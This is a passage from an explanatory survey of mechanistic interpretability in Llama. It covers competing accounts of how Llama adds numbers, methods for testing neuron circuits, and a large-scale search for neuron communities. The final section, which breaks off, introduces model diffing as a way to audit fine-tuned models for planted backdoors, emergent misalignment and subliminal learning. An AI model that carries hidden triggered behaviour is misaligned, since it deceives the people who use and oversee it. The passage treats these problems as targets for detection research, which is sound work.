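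For longer periods, the outputs of several neurons combine. On the circle with period 10, for example, one neuron's output might point to 144°, the angle for sums ending in 4, and another's to 216°, the angle for sums ending in 6. If both fire equally on 36 + 59, their combined output points to 180°, the angle for sums ending in 5, although neither neuron would be labelled "5".

Gating could also supply the multiplication missing from the helix account. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have a gate that responds mainly to one number and an up vector that responds mainly to the other, and they multiply the results. For 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, the product of the cosines is −0.65 and the product of the sines is 0.35. Subtracting the second from the first gives −1, the cosine of 180°, which is the angle for their sum, 95.

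For plain addition, however, the gates of all 28 neurons respond to both numbers, and so do the up vectors. The alignment search also separated the two inputs less cleanly, with about 62–64% accuracy compared with at least 93% in the other tasks. It is therefore less clear how layer 18 combines 36 and 59 than how it combines a time and a number of hours.

### Where the explanations agree

Nikankin et al. and Feucht et al. probably found some of the same kinds of neurons, although they used different versions of Llama and chose neurons differently. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, simply ranking neurons by importance on arithmetic prompts recovered 61% to 93% of the layer-18 neurons. Neuron 1463 in layer 17 of Llama 3, the one for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, also looks very much like a period-5 neuron.

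In fact, the test that matched neurons to rules can't tell the two descriptions apart. It takes the sums on which a neuron fires most strongly and checks whether they fit the rule. Consider a neuron whose activation is a smooth wave with period 5:

| Remainder when divided by 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth wave | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Simple detector | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

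In both rows, the strongest fifth of the activations come from numbers with a remainder of 2, so both neurons get a perfect score for the same rule. The label "remainder 2" is accurate for both, but it doesn't describe how the smooth-wave neuron responds to the other four fifths of the numbers.

Voting and rotation can also be two descriptions of the same computation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses small networks that add numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Each neuron's output follows a wave, and the combined outputs determine the answer by majority vote. Whether someone calls this a collection of votes or an algorithm depends partly on whether they are describing one neuron or all of them.

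In even more general terms, the model in all three explanations combines partial facts about the answer, such as that it is odd, ends in 5 and is close to 95. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where separate paths handle the rough size of the answer and its exact digits.

### Where they conflict, and how to decide

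Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use a collection of separate rules rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark see evidence that models learn a real mathematical algorithm from ordinary text. These explanations lead to different predictions about errors. A model with separate rules may have good rules for some numbers and poor ones for others. Rotation is the same operation for every pair, so the model's errors should depend more on how precisely it represents the angles.

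A model could reuse a bag of rules for months and hours as easily as a general algorithm, so its reuse of the same neurons doesn't show which it has learned. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found neurons in Llama 3 that matter whether a sum appears in symbols, Python code or a word problem, and classified them by the same kinds of rules. When the model failed in one format, they copied in these neurons' activations from a correct run of the same sum in another. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. But these late neurons help to write the answer, so copying their activations may copy the answer itself, however the model worked it out.

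A better test would replace the neurons' activations with what each explanation predicts. Researchers could fit an on/off rule and a smooth wave to each of the 28 neurons on some sums, then substitute each set of predictions on new sums. If the two neurons in the example with output angles for 4 and 6 followed waves that peak on sums ending in those digits, each would fire at about 81% of its peak on 95. Substituting the waves would preserve this activity, while strict on/off rules would switch both neurons off and lose the information that the answer ends in 5. If the rules worked as well as the waves, the bag of heuristics would be the better description. Kantamneni and Tegmark did the wave half of this comparison on the inputs to GPT-J's neurons.

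Even if the waves won, that wouldn't show how the model combines the two numbers. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes small networks that place numbers on circles but average the two points instead of adding their angles. The average points in the right direction, but it gets shorter the further apart the two points are. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the strength of the signal in this "Pizza" algorithm is proportional to $|\cos(\pi(a-b)/T)|$, while in the Clock algorithm it doesn't depend on this difference. Sums with the same answer should therefore separate them, as on the circle with period 10:

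| Sum | Relative signal with Clock | Relative signal with Pizza |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 47 + 48 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 36 + 59 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 45 + 50 | 1 | 0 |

Llama may use both methods, or neither exactly. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model. Different models may also add differently. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), networks trained from scratch on addition with single-token answers could learn several strategies, and their final representations depended on the training algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract method, which identifies a number from its approximate remainders. Someone satisfied with that level of description may not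 need to choose between them.

This is mixed evidence that readable neurons will lead to readable circuits. Researchers can agree on when a neuron fires and what it adds to the residual stream, and still disagree about the algorithm it belongs to. Better labels wouldn't settle that disagreement, and whether any experiment can single out one explanation is a separate, formal question. But knowing the neurons has narrowed the dispute a great deal. The experiments on layer 18 count strongly against Llama finding a month by going round a circle of 12, and they leave a small set of neurons on which the remaining explanations make different predictions. Testing both the rules and the waves on every sum of two numbers up to 100 would take only about 20,000 runs of the model.

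## Testing whether a circuit explanation is correct

A circuit explanation claims that certain neurons produce a behaviour and that they do it by a certain computation. In the dispute over how Llama adds numbers, researchers largely agree on the neurons but not on the computation. Many common tests check only whether researchers have the right neurons. Here are the main tests, roughly from weakest to strongest:

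| Test | What a good result rules out | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity: ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour | The neurons don't matter | They may be a small part of the mechanism, or the ablation may have damaged the model in general |
| Sufficiency: the behaviour survives ablating everything else | The circuit lacks something essential | It may include useless neurons, and another circuit may work as well |
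| Random groups: other groups of the same size do worse | Any group of this size would have done | The description of what the neurons do |
| New inputs: the explanation predicts where the circuit will matter | The explanation fits only the texts used to find it | Another explanation may make the same predictions |
| Causal scrubbing: the behaviour survives swapping activations that the explanation treats as equivalent | The behaviour depends on something in those activations that the explanation ignores | The explanation may be too vague to fail |

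The completeness and faithfulness scores that Arora and colleagues used for subject-verb agreement are versions of the necessity and sufficiency tests.

### Six neurons and the word "an"

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Igor Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire used an automated search to find groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer between 2 and 14, that make the model follow "an" with a word starting with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", Llama's top prediction is normally "essential", at 75% probability. Ablating the six neurons changes the top prediction to "crucial", at 33%.

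To measure how much an ablation changes the model's predictions, they use the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p(t)$ is the normal probability of token $t$ and $q(t)$ is its probability after the ablation. It is zero if nothing changes. If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 would mean that the token's probability fell to 82%, and a divergence of 0.7 that it fell to about 50%. A group passes on a prompt if removing it gives at least 0.7 and keeping it while removing the other neurons in its layers gives at most 0.2.

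The researchers sampled 8,000 prompts ending in the article "an", whether or not the group had passed on them. They set neurons in the six layers to zero at the last token. In some tests, they did not zero four "always-on" neurons, which are among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts.

| Neurons set to zero, out of 86,016 in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
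| --- | --- | --- |
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |
| Six chosen at random | Mostly near 0 | Not given |

The second row is a necessary check on the third, because any ten neurons in these six layers would look sufficient if the model didn't need the layers.

Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing them along with nearly everything else in their layers. Presumably some of the other neurons favor different predictions, and the six normally outweigh them. The damage measured in a necessity test therefore depends partly on which neurons remain.

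The sufficiency result is also limited because the test left the other 26 MLP layers, all the attention heads and all the earlier tokens intact. The six neurons and the four always-on ones can replace the rest of their own layers at this position, but they can't produce "essential" by themselves.

Six random neurons are an easy control to beat, since most neurons do little on any given token. Shilov and colleagues used a harder control for their whole collection of groups. They swapped neurons between groups within each layer, so the shuffled groups still contained neurons that mattered for something. On 2.9% of prompts, at least one shuffled group passed, compared with 9.9% for the real groups. Passing on a single prompt is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than passing on thousands of prompts that share a clear pattern.

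The "an" group does have such a pattern. Across millions of prompts that the search hadn't used, the full group passed the test on 20,339, and 99.7% of these ended in "an". The group therefore rarely matters elsewhere, and in the sample of 8,000 it usually mattered after "an". The exceptions include set phrases such as "to give you an", where the model predicts "example" anyway.

It is still unclear whether the neurons promote words that are spelled with an initial vowel or words that are pronounced with one. The two descriptions differ on "hour" and "university". Checking which tokens each neuron promotes would suggest the answer, and testing the model on prompts that call for words like these could then confirm it.

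*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) develops formal statistical versions of these tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about half the time. In the independence test, the model's performance without the circuit should be unrelated to its normal performance. A third test looks for unnecessary connections in the circuit by comparing the effect of removing each one with the effect of removing a connection from a useless path added at random.

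They applied the three tests to six circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers. The two circuits that programmers had written into the model passed all three. None of the four that researchers had found in trained models passed the equivalence test, and two failed all three tests. Even so, those four were far from random parts of the model. Perfect equivalence is a very strict standard, so a circuit can fall short of it and still explain a good deal.

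### Removing neurons in combination

To see how the six "an" neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group had passed. They ablated the rest of the six layers, apart from the always-on neurons, and then tried all $2^6 = 64$ ways of keeping or removing the six. Each neuron is in a different layer, so its layer number is enough to identify it:

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
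| --- | --- |
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Only 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons causes a change of at most about 0.01, so someone who tested only this way would conclude that none of them matters. When the neurons are added one at a time, starting from none, the layer-14 neuron restores most of the behaviour. This isn't enough to call that neuron the mechanism, because the model does just as well without it if the other five are present.

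The researchers call this redundant voting. The neurons contribute unequally to the same result, and several combinations of them are enough to produce it. A search that discards any neuron whose removal does little harm could end with the neurons in layers 5 and 14, or perhaps those in layers 5 and 12, depending on the order it tries them in. Either pair would test as sufficient or nearly so, but reporting only one pair would miss the redundancy.

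Redundancy can also look stronger than it is, because probabilities level off near 100%. For example, if words starting with a vowel begin 3 logits behind the others and each of six neurons adds 2 logits to their score, then with all six neurons they are 9 logits ahead and have a probability of 99.99%. With five neurons they are 7 ahead and still have 99.9%, while with only one they are 1 behind and have 27%. Removing one of the six neurons therefore hardly changes the probability, but it lowers the logit difference by 2. Measuring both would help to distinguish a neuron that does nothing from one that contributes but isn't needed.

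Not every group is redundant. A group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps Llama copy a name from earlier in the text. When a text about malware disguised as "Delta.exe" later says users "should check the", Llama continues with "Delta". With the group ablated, it predicts "location" instead. Removing one neuron in layer 23 raises the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, even with the other six still working. Testing neurons one at a time would therefore find this neuron, although the same method can fail completely for other groups.

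Testing every subset of neurons is practical only for small groups. Six neurons have 64 subsets, but 28 have about 268 million, and a circuit of 200 has about $10^{60}$. Testing all pairs is feasible but not always enough. In the "an" group, removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 gives 0.65, and the damage becomes severe only when the layer 12 neuron is also removed.

### Causal scrubbing

Even a perfect set of ablations would show only which neurons the model depends on, because a researcher would ablate them the same way whatever they thought the neurons computed. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests the explanation of what the neurons compute.

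Suppose the explanation is that the layer-14 neuron in the "an" group responds only to whether the latest word is "an". Then swapping its activation between any two texts that end in "an" should not change the model's prediction. To test this, a researcher could run "Diagnostic services play an" and replace the neuron's activation with the one from "She peeled an". The explanation also implies that every neuron it leaves out is irrelevant, so the researcher would replace those neurons' activations with ones from arbitrary texts. If the prediction changes, the behaviour depends on something the explanation ignores.

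In its full form, the method makes these swaps separately for every path through the model, because a neuron's output may matter to one later neuron and not to another. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes this infeasible. Llama's 32 MLP layers alone give about 4.3 billion paths, even with each layer treated as a single unit, because a signal can pass through or skip each one. The six "an" neurons have only 64 paths among them, so a full test of this group may be feasible.

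Passing the test doesn't prove an explanation correct. An explanation that treats every text as different allows no swaps, so it can't fail even though it explains nothing. The test is most useful for explanations with strong claims about what the model ignores.

Goodfire ran a partial version of this test by simulating single neurons, and Kantamneni and Tegmark ran another by substituting waves in GPT-J. The experiments on the "an" group used only ablation, which Shilov and colleagues describe as a first step towards finding the mechanism.

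### How the method of ablation changes the answer

Zero and mean ablation remove different information, so their results can differ without either being wrong. Setting the six "an" neurons to zero silences them. Setting them to their averages over ordinary text would nearly silence them if they fire mainly after "an", since "an" makes up a small share of words. But if the researchers took the averages over prompts that all end in "an", the neurons would keep promoting vowels, and the ablation would probably seem to have little effect.

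Miller and colleagues showed how much this matters for one of the best-known circuits, found in GPT-2. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should answer "Mary". The original researchers had reported that their circuit of attention heads recovered 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names. Other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The results depended on these choices:

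- whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them
- whether to use average activations or activations from another prompt
- whether to ablate at every token or only at those the circuit specifies
- whether to average the logit differences before or after converting them to percentages

The scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts.

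Even when the program a model runs is known, which circuit is correct can depend on the choice of ablation. Miller and colleagues tested this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what share of the letters so far are "x". One of the transformer's connections carries information about each token's position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Replacing the activation with one from another text preserves the information, because the positions are the same in every text, so the connection can be left out.

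They recommended deciding what the circuit should explain, then choosing the ablation to match. In the flower example, mean ablation suits a study of how the model picks the right name, and zero ablation suits one that also covers how it predicts that a name should come next.

A test can also overstate a circuit's accuracy if it is too loose, keeping more connections than the search selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping every outgoing connection from the components involved, rather than only the selected connections, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Arora and colleagues' test of neuron connections may have been too loose in the same way.

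Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, which researchers call the hydra effect. If removing a neuron makes a later one respond more strongly, the output may hardly change even though the removed neuron normally contributes substantially to it. This differs from redundant voting, in which the other neurons were already contributing before the ablation.

The "an" experiment partly separates the two. The layer-14 neuron is the last of the six, so removing it can't change what the other five do at that token. Either the normal contribution of those five was enough, or layers 15 to 31 compensated. A researcher could test for compensation by holding the neurons in those later layers at their normal activations during the ablation. If the prediction then changed more than before, they had been compensating.

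### Checking against random networks

If a method finds a convincing circuit in a network that has learned nothing, its success on a trained network means little. Meloux and colleagues, whose dead-salmon comparison concerned exactly this risk, propose a simple test. A researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on $B$ copies with randomised weights, and records how well the explanation fits each time. The p-value is

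$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T$ is the fit on the trained network, $T_b$ is the fit on random copy $b$, and the numerator counts the copies that did at least as well. With 20 copies, none of which matches the trained network, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Researchers trained simple classifiers to tell whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT and of copies with randomised weights. The classifiers for BERT beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the randomised copies. Beating guessing therefore doesn't show that BERT represents sentiment at every layer. Words such as "awful" give away much of the answer, and enough of that information survives a pass through random weights for a classifier to use it.

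In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with written descriptions. They trained SAEs on Pythia models, a family of open language models, and on randomised versions of them, then had a language model describe the learned features. The descriptions often scored about as well for the random models, especially the larger ones. But the random models' features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while the trained models' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

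Neurons in a random network might be harder to describe than learned features, since an SAE can search for combinations that are easy to describe. Still, the finding matters for neurons whose descriptions reduce to a single word. Running Goodfire's full search on a randomised Llama would show how many groups pass the tests without any learned computation. The shuffled groups can't show this, because they came from the trained model.

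### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit can pass every control and still not be the only one that does. Meloux and colleagues give a minimal example. A network receives an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, and two neurons, $A$ and $B$, both copy it. The output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero gives these outputs:

| What is working | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, with A forced to 1 | Input 0, with B forced to 1 |
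| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits match the network perfectly. Choosing the smallest doesn't settle which is correct, because $A$ and $B$ are equally small. If researchers force one neuron to the value it would have on another input, only the circuit with both neurons matches the network every time. In a large model, though, they don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

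An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), counted the possible explanations of a tiny trained network. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and on average there were 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

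They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched each algorithm's steps under intervention. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total. So tests stronger than ablation don't guarantee a single explanation either.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks per neuron, so it's hard to say whether they would have more interpretations or fewer. Many of the interpretations also come from calling any consistent pattern of activations a logic gate, and knowing how a neuron behaves on a wide range of text might rule out a large share of them.

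Bayat Makou and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They ran the same search with common tokens, rare tokens and mixtures of the two, repeating each run three times, and obtained 75 circuits.

The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different connections. These differences came from the search, which had picked different members of a large set of equally good circuits, and not from the model handling rare words differently. Connections found with one set of tokens also worked on the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the conditions was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

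Insensitive tests don't explain this result, because the same tests told two mechanisms apart when the researchers trained small transformers to use different rules depending on a cue. However, the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP layers, so individual neurons could still specialise in common or rare tokens. The researchers recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

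Having several valid circuits can be harmless. Physicists describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, and Méloux and colleagues allow that any explanation may do if it predicts and controls the behaviour. But someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know every circuit that can produce it. In the two-neuron network, someone relying on a perfectly faithful explanation that mentions only $A$ would delete $A$ and find that the behaviour hadn't changed.

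### How hard finding a circuit can be

Searching for a better circuit also has theoretical limits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of the problem for MLPs whose neurons are the units. One of the simplest, which they call Bounded Local Sufficient Circuit, is:

*Given an MLP $M$, an input $x$ and a whole number $u$ no larger than the number of neurons in $M$, find a circuit $C$ in $M$ with at most $u$ neurons such that $C(x) = M(x)$, or report that none exists.*

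Deciding whether such a circuit exists is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. The problem remains hard even if we limit the number of layers or accept a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the problem is in a class believed to be harder still, because a single unchecked input could prove a proposed circuit wrong.

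These results are about finding circuits. Testing a given circuit on a given text takes only one extra run of the model. For subject-verb agreement, a different set of 100 neurons might have worked as well as the 200 that RelP found. Llama has more than $10^{757}$ possible sets of 200 neurons, which is too many to check.

Some weaker problems are easy, such as finding a sufficient circuit and one neuron whose removal breaks it. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes, then put the last one back. That neuron is a breaking point, although the circuit may still contain many neurons it doesn't need. In the "an" group, the breaking point would depend on which neurons the researcher had already removed. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that common search methods often solve this easier problem, which would explain why the resulting circuits are useful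 but inconsistent and larger than necessary.

Checking a group of neurons for redundancy is hard in general but manageable when the group is small, as in the experiment with 64 subsets.

These are worst-case results. They show only that some networks are difficult, and those networks may look nothing like a trained language model. Software solves many practical logic puzzles from a class that is also NP-complete, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a circuit for a single input can be translated into such a puzzle.

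They accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. That evidence comes largely from circuits of attention heads and layers, and the poor results could be due to the methods or the units rather than the difficulty of the problem. The neuron circuits for agreement and "an" are more encouraging. Neither is known to be the smallest possible circuit, but an explanation seldom requires the smallest one.

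Other researchers look for narrower guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops search methods that come with proofs about the circuits they return. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the examples used to find it. Such a guarantee would address an instability the paper describes in earlier work, where paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuit.

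Readable neurons don't make any of these problems easier in theory, because the problems are formally defined in terms of neurons and outputs, not what the neurons mean. They also don't reduce the number of runs a given test takes, but they can help researchers choose which hypotheses to test. For instance, the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 fall into six groups according to the period of their activations. Removing whole groups in every combination would take 64 ablations per sum, compared with 268 million for every combination of individual neurons. This would show which periods can compensate for the loss of others, but it would miss redundancy between neurons with the same period.

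## From single behaviours to a whole model

Researchers picked subject-verb agreement, state capitals and addition partly because they expected these behaviours to be manageable, so success on them doesn't show how much of a model's ordinary work neuron circuits could explain. In November 2026, Igor Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire tried to measure this in Llama 3.1 8B. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* starts from neurons that repeatedly matter together, which it calls communities, rather than from a behaviour. It then investigates what each community does. The six "an" neurons came from this search.

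### Searching ten million prompts

The team used ten million prompts, half from educational web pages, a quarter from English Wikipedia and a quarter from web pages about mathematics. They added about half a million more of particular kinds, such as computer code, quiz questions and texts that switch language. On each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last token by

$$a = \left| h \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|$$

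where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat{y}$ is the token the model considers most likely to come next. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, so each prompt contributed 150 neurons. They left out the last two layers, where the scores were spread over more neurons.

Both factors in the score mattered. In a trial with one million prompts, communities built from the full score explained 9.9% of the test prompts, compared with 6.3% using only the gradient and 2.7% using only the activation. The activation-only result was slightly lower than that of communities with shuffled members. Goodfire's descriptions of neurons are most accurate for strong activations, but the neurons that fire most strongly on a text are evidently not a good guide to which ones determine the next token.

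The team then linked neurons that appeared together unusually often. A raw count would be misleading, because two neurons that each matter on many prompts will often coincide by chance. They used a z-score instead, which measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij} - \mu_{ij}}{\sigma_{ij}}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of prompts on which both neurons appear, $\mu_{ij}$ is the number expected if they were unrelated, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the typical random variation in that number.

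Suppose one neuron appears on 100,000 of the ten million prompts and another on 10,000. By chance they would appear together about 100 times, give or take 10, so 200 coincidences would give a z-score of about 10. Two neurons that each appear on a million prompts would appear together by chance about 100,000 times, give or take 300 or so, so 100,500 coincidences would give a z-score below 2. The researchers kept only links with a z-score of at least 8 and at least five coincidences, so they would keep the first pair and drop the second.

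The team divided this graph into communities with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding tightly linked clusters. Under the scoring rule they chose, merging two clusters improves the score only if the average weight of all the pairs between them is greater than a setting called the resolution, $\gamma$. Two clusters of three neurons have nine pairs between them, so merging them requires a total weight above 288 at a resolution of 32 and above 9,216 at a resolution of 1,024. No one resolution suits every behaviour, so the team ran the algorithm at six resolutions, doubling from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the results. They removed 17 "always-on" neurons and discarded any community with more than 128 members.

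In the final step, they tested the communities on nearly nine million new prompts from the same sources. They repeated the necessity and sufficiency tests they had used on the "an" group and added a third requirement: removing everything in the tested layers except the always-on neurons had to change the prediction substantially. Otherwise a community could look sufficient in layers that barely affected the prediction.

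A community could pass in all its layers or only some. The researchers tried every unbroken run in its list of layers, so a community spread over six layers had 21 chances to pass on each prompt. Some passes will therefore be luck, and the results need to be compared with shuffled communities, which had the same number of chances.

### How much the communities explain

| Requirement | Largest community allowed | Share of new prompts |
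| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one layer explained | 128 neurons | 10.3% |
| At least four layers explained | 128 neurons | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers explained | 128 neurons | 3.3% |
| At least one layer explained | 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| At least eight layers explained | 16 neurons | 2.5% |

Shuffled communities explained at least one layer on about 3% of prompts, so roughly seven of the 10.3 percentage points seem to depend on having the right neurons together. The subtraction is approximate because a shuffled community can still pass legitimately if it happens to keep the one neuron that matters. The 3% also applies only to the one-layer requirement. Shuffled communities would probably explain twelve layers at once less often, so chance may account for less of the 3.3% than of the 10.3%.

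"Explained" here means only that, on a prompt that meets the one-layer requirement, a community accounts for what one MLP layer contributes at the last token. The other 31 MLP layers, all the attention heads and all computation at earlier tokens run normally and remain unexplained.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much of the MLPs' work this covers. Averaged over all prompts, the community that explains the most layers on each prompt must explain between 0.6 and 1.6 layers. Llama has 32 layers, so the communities account for about 2–5% of the MLP layers' contributions at the last token. This estimate is somewhat generous because the layers are tested as a set, and a set of twelve can pass when only three of them matter.

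More searching of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, so large improvements would probably require a different method. The best single resolution explained 5.7% of prompts and the six together explained 10.3%, but a sweep of 14 resolutions reached only 10.4%. The trial with a tenth as many prompts had already reached 9.9%, although on a different set of test prompts.

### What the communities do

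At the best single resolution, 5,281 communities each explained at least ten of the new prompts. The researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra up to 100 of each community's prompts, with Llama's predictions before and after ablation, and had it classify the community.

| Class | What a community in it might do | Share of communities | Share of the prompts they explain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common phrases | Complete "take into account" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
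| Token suppression | Stop the model overusing a word such as "salt" | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Close a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Sub-word completion | Finish a word or name that is split into tokens | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Topic | Promote words about football | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Copy a name from earlier in the text | 3.7% | 2.9% |
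| Other | Have no consistent effect | 5.3% | 2.5% |

The shares in the last column are of only the prompts these communities explain, which are at most 5.7% of all prompts. Common phrases therefore account for no more than 1.8% of all prompts, and retrieval and computation for no more than 0.17%, or about one prompt in 600.

Many of the communities have very specific functions. One promotes "each" when the phrase "each other" fits, as in "farmers often come together to help", but not when "each" would mean something else. Another, made up of two neurons in layer 29, suppresses the word "fractions". After "we could conceivably give", Llama assigns "fractions" a probability of 21%, which rises to 74% without the two neurons. This community makes sense only as a correction to the rest of the model, which would otherwise overuse the word.

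One of the broader communities for retrieval and computation has 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 and supports multiplication and division in plain sums, prime factorisation and conversions from kilometres to miles. Removing it changed Llama's top completion of "799 = 17 x" from 47, which is correct, to 43. Nobody chose these tasks in advance or labelled them as related for the search, which makes the shared community more interesting than one found on a list of multiplication problems.

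Grammar is the most efficient class, with about 150 communities covering 15.3% of the explained prompts. Shilov and colleagues suggest that dedicating a small group of neurons to one job uses up capacity but may be worthwhile for common computations that need an exact answer. They also note that their search finds common behaviours more easily, so the pattern may come partly from the method.

The class percentages are less reliable than the coverage figures. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled each community in one request and ran no experiments. The researchers also told it how often two of the rarer labels had come up when people reviewed 1,378 communities by hand, and that much higher rates would mean it was applying them too loosely. This guidance may improve the labels, but it could also pull the totals towards what the researchers expected. The researchers present the classes only as illustrations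 of what the communities might do.

### Why 10.3% is not an upper limit

The search looks only at the last token. When the model answers "2+5=", some neurons may process the numbers at earlier positions and others may add them at the equals sign, but the search can't connect the two sets. The circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" would leave out all the neurons that respond to "secretaries".

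At any one resolution, the Leiden algorithm puts each neuron in a single community, so a neuron that takes part in two mechanisms can be grouped with at most one of them. Pooling six resolutions allows some overlap, but only between communities from different runs.

Keeping only five neurons per layer also makes it harder to find behaviours that depend on many neurons. If 50 neurons in one layer contributed equally to a fact, the search would keep at most five of them on each prompt, and small differences in the text could change which five. This may be one reason retrieval scores so low. Shone and Dunlap found that facts usually depend on many neurons that are readable but individually dispensable, and a method built to find small groups would miss most of these.

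Redundant layers cause a similar problem. If Llama can predict a word without any of the layers a community belongs to, the prompt counts as unexplained, even if the community contributes to the prediction and its function is obvious.

A better search could therefore find much more, but nobody knows how much. Shilov and colleagues expect that some of the unexplained prompts involve computations that no small group of neurons carries out. Their results don't distinguish these prompts from ones where such a group exists but the search missed it.

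### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Someone auditing a model may not need to explain all of it, because often they only want to know what a particular round of training changed. For example, fine-tuning can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. An Anthropic post compares the auditor's job to reviewing a software update, where a "diff" tool shows programmers the 50 lines that changed so they don't have to reread a million. Researchers call the equivalent for neural networks model diffing.

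Neurons suit this kind of comparison because fine-tuning doesn't renumber them. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the base model is still neuron 2760 in layer 28 afterwards, so an auditor can compare the two versions directly. A model the size of Llama 3.1 8B requires fewer than half a million comparisons, whereas searching for changed connections would involve a hundred billion pairs of neurons.

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of several fine-tuned models with its base version. Researchers had deliberately given these models one of three kinds of problem:

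- backdoors
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from training data that seems to have nothing to do with them

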